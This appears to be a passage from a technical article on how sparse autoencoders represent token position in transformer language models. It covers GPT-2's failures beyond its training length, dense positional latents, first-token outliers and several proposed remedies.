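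GPT-2 rewrites and lengthens the position signal, so position could still be the cause after the first layer, even though the rows of $W_{pos}$ are short compared with the stream there. Song and Zhong found that the positional means remain prominent through most of the network and then fade in the last layers, where the autoencoders also perform better. This pattern suggests that position is the cause, but later tokens also have more context than any token in training. Running 128-token passages with higher position numbers would separate the two explanations.

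### Length in rotary models

Autoencoders for the rotary Pythia models do not seem to fail in this way. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports measurements for a released Pythia-160M autoencoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active at a time. Each error in the table is the fraction of variance the autoencoder leaves unexplained, and PC1 is the first principal component.

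| Tokens in the text | Variance along PC1 | Total error | Error outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The total error is five times as high for the longest texts because outlier tokens, which are easy to reconstruct, account for less of the variance in those texts. Although the increase resembles a milder form of GPT-2's problem, the error outside PC1 falls slightly. This supports the idea that rotary models avoid this problem, provided that this autoencoder was trained on texts much shorter than 2,049 tokens.

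A likely reason is that a rotary model has no unseen rows of $W_{pos}$ to add to the stream. Its positional means are also a smaller part of the stream. These means can still change beyond the language model's context window, so an autoencoder may fail there along with the model.

### Dense latents in GPT-2's middle layers

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders at OpenAI on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, using texts of 64 tokens. They then examined the latents that were active most often in several autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The same ones kept recurring:

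| Latent | Share of tokens on which it is active | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Late position | about 40% | grows towards the end of the text |
| Early position | about 35% | grows towards the start, leaving out the first token |
| First token | about 30% | largest at the first token |
| Repetition | about 20% | largest on dates, chapter numbers and other repetitive text |

The early and late latents match the opposed pair that suits a straight line. The helix makes only an eighth of a turn in 64 positions, which may be why two dense latents replace the tiles. However, the comparison with layer 0 can't confirm this, because the autoencoders also differ in layer, training method and text length.

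Gao and colleagues suspect that the TopK rule often suppresses the weaker activations of the early and late latents. If so, a positional latent can be inactive because content latents have stronger activations. Its activation then depends partly on the text, and some positional information ends up in the reconstruction error.

The first-token latent usually has an activation between 14.6 and 14.8 at the first token and much smaller values elsewhere. Only one token in 64 is a first token, so about 95 per cent of the latent's activations occur at other positions. These look meaningless, and the researchers attribute them to interference with the first-token direction. An analyst would label the latent correctly from its strongest activations alone but would find no pattern in a random sample.

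### Context, paragraph and sentence position in Gemma

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) looked for positional latents in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model that uses rotary position embeddings. They used autoencoders from Google's Gemma Scope release, with about 16,000 latents per layer, and counted a latent as dense if it was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens.

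For each dense latent, they projected the residual stream onto its decoder direction over 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They computed the rank correlation between this projection and the number of tokens since the start of the text, the last line break or the last full stop. A rank correlation is 1 if one quantity always rises as the other rises, and −1 if it always falls as the other rises. They used projections instead of activations because a direction can carry positional information even when the latent is below its activation threshold.

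Latents with a correlation above 0.4 in absolute value counted as positional. Those that track the start of the text occur throughout the model, while those that track paragraphs and sentences are common only before layer 10. One paragraph latent in layer 5 did not respond to line breaks added purely for formatting, so it seems to track actual paragraphs rather than the line breaks used as a proxy for them.

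This method finds dense latents whose activation changes steadily with position, but it misses tiles. A tile that covers positions 480 to 544 is active on about 6 per cent of tokens, too few to count as dense. Even without the density requirement, its correlation with position would be close to zero, because its activation rises and then falls around the middle of the text. The results therefore cannot show whether Gemma's autoencoders also learn tiles. The correlation threshold is also loose, since a rank correlation of 0.4 leaves 84 per cent of the variation in ranks unexplained.

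The sentence and paragraph latents resemble the word-number code that Nanda looked for in GPT-2. Subtracting positional means would likewise leave most of this information in place.

### Real directions and unstable latents

Dense latents conflict with the aim of finding sparse features, and some researchers have added penalties to the training objective to remove them. Gao and colleagues noticed that the ten densest latents often included pairs with opposite decoder directions. They conjectured that optimization had failed and that the less dense latent in each pair cancels the other's false activations.

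Sun, Stolfo and colleagues argue that dense latents reflect real properties of the residual stream. They trained an autoencoder on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents, and trained another autoencoder on what remained. The second autoencoder had almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. The results were similar for two dictionary sizes, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

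They interpret opposite pairs as two halves of a line, since each latent can represent only one sign. Their measurements favour this view over cancellation. Two latents can cancel each other only when both are active on the same token, but most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens had a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder weights. If one encoder computes $w\cdot x + b_1$ and the other $-w\cdot x + b_2$, both can be positive only when $w\cdot x$ lies between $-b_1$ and $b_2$. Large activations of both latents on one token would require large positive biases. Counting how often the two are active together would determine which interpretation fits a particular pair, including the pairs in GPT-2.

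The retraining experiment is weaker evidence about position than about dense latents in general. Layer 25 is the model's last layer. Many dense latents there relate to the next token's first letter or the model's uncertainty, and there are no sentence or paragraph latents. The dense subspace may also contain more variance than the subspace removed for comparison. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and accept that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

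Delisle and Tan show how a real direction can produce unreliable latents. They trained autoencoders on the same data with different random seeds and ranked the latents by how much deleting each one raised the language model's loss. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Many of the important latents jointly reconstructed PC1, a well-defined direction that each run divided among a different set of latents.

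Training with a penalty on the size of activations raised the share of important GPT-2 latents that recurred across seeds from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The original latents had split a real direction in a way that was an artefact of the training objective. The same could be true of a positional curve, since many ways of tiling it with latents fit about equally well. It is therefore worth checking whether a positional latent recurs under another seed before naming it.

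### Leaving out the first position

In GPT-2, PC1 is almost entirely an effect of the extreme vector at position 0. Delisle and Tan measured its share of the variance in middle layers with and without that position, using texts of up to 128 tokens:

| Model | All tokens | First position left out | Special tokens left out as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
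| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Leaving out the first position solves the problem in GPT-2 and in Llama with BOS, but not in Pythia or Qwen, which have outliers at other positions. In Gemma, it worked only when the special tokens were left out too, possibly because padding had moved BOS away from the first index. It is therefore safer to identify BOS by its token ID than by its index.

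The first position also distorts the standard measure of an autoencoder's quality. When that position is included, GPT-2's autoencoders explain 99.6 per cent of the variance, but they leave about 14 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

Leaving outliers out of training helps less than leaving them out of the evaluation. Delisle and Tan removed every training token whose norm was more than ten times the median. On ordinary tokens, the error outside PC1 fell by 1.5 per cent in GPT-2, 1.4 per cent in Gemma and 0.4 per cent in Pythia, but rose by 23 per cent in Qwen. The resulting autoencoders could not reconstruct the outliers. When their reconstructions replaced the residual stream at every token, GPT-2's loss was 5.32, against 4.11 with the standard autoencoder. An analyst who leaves BOS out of training should therefore keep the original vector at that position when running the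 rest of the model.

Training an autoencoder without BOS vectors also reduces its coverage. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues counted 105 universal neurons that respond to BOS, and such an autoencoder cannot capture what those neurons contribute at that position.

Delisle and Tan's preferred method keeps all tokens. It removes the PC1 component from each vector, trains the autoencoder on the rest, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents that recur under another seed rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. The error outside PC1 fell by 33.9 per cent in Qwen and by less than 5 per cent in the other models. In GPT-2, the method in effect handles position 0 separately, but it does not address the smaller differences between later positions.

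### Training on longer texts

The obvious remedy for autoencoders that fail after position 127 is to train them on texts as long as those the analyst plans to study. GPT-2's autoencoders work well up to their training length, which is good indirect evidence that this would help. Further training an existing autoencoder on a few longer texts might also be enough, but this is conjecture.

Longer texts require more of the dictionary to represent position. At the rate of 50 latents for 128 positions, covering all 1,024 would take 400 latents, or 1.6 per cent of the 24,576. The true number could be lower, because GPT-2's first hundred or so position vectors are less regular than the rest. Training on longer texts also will not make all positions equally easy to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues found that the error rose with position even within 64 tokens, which they attribute to the stream containing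 more features after more text.

If training on longer sequences is impractical, the analyst can limit the reported results to positions within the training sequence length. Someone using a published autoencoder needs to know that length, which may be much shorter than the language model's context window.

### Subtracting positional means before training

A more direct approach is to take position out of the autoencoder's input. With the overall average $\mu$ and the positional mean $\text{pos}_i$ removed, the encoder computes

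$$z_k = w_k\cdot(x_i - \mu - \text{pos}_i) + b_k$$

Subtracting $\mu$ and $\text{pos}_i$ before encoding removes the term $w_k\cdot\text{pos}_i$, which makes a latent's threshold vary with position. After reconstruction, the analyst adds $\mu$ and $\text{pos}_i$ back before passing the vector to the rest of the model.

The studies discussed so far do not test this, but *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests the simpler version, which subtracts only an overall centre. A large $w_k\cdot\mu$ can keep a latent below its threshold on every input, so it never activates. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75 per cent of latents were dead after ordinary training, and a common method for reviving them left about 25 per cent dead. With centring, almost none were dead, and the autoencoder recovered more biological concepts than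 the ordinary one. A shift that varies with position could cause a milder form of this problem, but the experiment does not show that removing it would improve the latents.

At GPT-2's layer 0, one can predict the result without training an autoencoder. Subtracting the position-dependent part of $W_{pos}[i]$ leaves $W_E[t] + \bar p$, which is the same at every position for a given token $t$. An autoencoder trained on these vectors would have no positional latents and could not fail at position 128.

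A related trick could help with an existing layer-0 autoencoder. To analyse a token at position 700, the analyst replaces row 700 of $W_{pos}$ in the stream with row 60, runs the autoencoder, and adds row 700 minus row 60 to the reconstruction. The swap gives the autoencoder an input that could have occurred in training. In later layers, the analyst would have to swap measured positional means instead, and the result would be only approximate because position and content do not simply add there.

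Subtracting position also removes some evidence. If the model computes with position, an autoencoder that never receives it cannot show which latents depend on it. The method is better for studying content than for studying the whole circuit.

### Keeping positional latents and labelling them

An analyst who keeps the positional latents has to identify them. Plotting each latent's average activation against position, on randomly cut texts and again on random tokens, reveals both tiles and dense latents. For latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph, activation should be plotted against distance from the last sentence or paragraph boundary.

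Gao and colleagues include a test of position in an automatic labelling method that describes each latent by short token patterns. The method inserts a padding token at the beginning of the text and checks whether the activation changes. A one-token shift easily exposes a first-token latent, but it would barely change the activation of a latent that covers twenty positions, so larger shifts are also necessary.

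Filtering latents by their decoder directions is quicker. Delisle and Tan excluded latents whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed at most 4 per cent of the active dictionary. Without any retraining, between 77.5 and 96 per cent of the 50 most important remaining latents recurred under another seed. The equivalent measure for position is $\lVert V^{\top} d_k\rVert^2$, the share of a latent's decoder direction that lies in the positional subspace. The threshold would have to be higher, because in GPT-2 small a random direction has an average share of 1.4 per cent in an 11-dimensional subspace.

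Positional latents lie in order along a curve, but labels such as "positions 40 to 50" can leave out this main structure even when they are accurate. An analyst studying how a head computes distance needs the angles between the latents' decoder directions, which a list of fifty separate labels does not contain. Grouping the latents and plotting their decoder directions together keeps that information.

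### Autoencoders that model the sequence

A standard autoencoder processes each token's vector separately. *Priors in Time* (2025) argues that this amounts to assuming features at different tokens are independent, which is false for text. Several newer designs drop this assumption, but they model how information persists from token to token rather than position.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the latents into a high-level and a low-level group. The training objective rewards high-level latents for activating similarly on adjacent tokens and differently in different texts. A purely positional latent meets the first condition because position changes slowly. If the tokens compared across texts are at the same position, the latent has the same activation on both, so it fails the second condition and the objective discourages it. If their positions differ, the latent could still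 end up in the high-level group with topic latents.

The method in *Priors in Time* uses attention over earlier tokens to predict part of the current vector, and encodes the rest, as new information, in sparse latents. A position signal that hardly changes between neighbouring tokens should mostly fall into the predictable part. That would leave less positional information in the sparse latents, but it would mix position with topic, style and everything else that persists across tokens.

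*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) criticizes both of these designs for dividing the features in advance. It instead learns a separate timescale for each latent. A latent that grows steadily through the text should get a long timescale, and a tile latent should get one that matches the width of its range. But a latent for the text's language or subject would also get a long timescale, so the analyst would still have to move the text to another position to distinguish it from the steadily growing latent.
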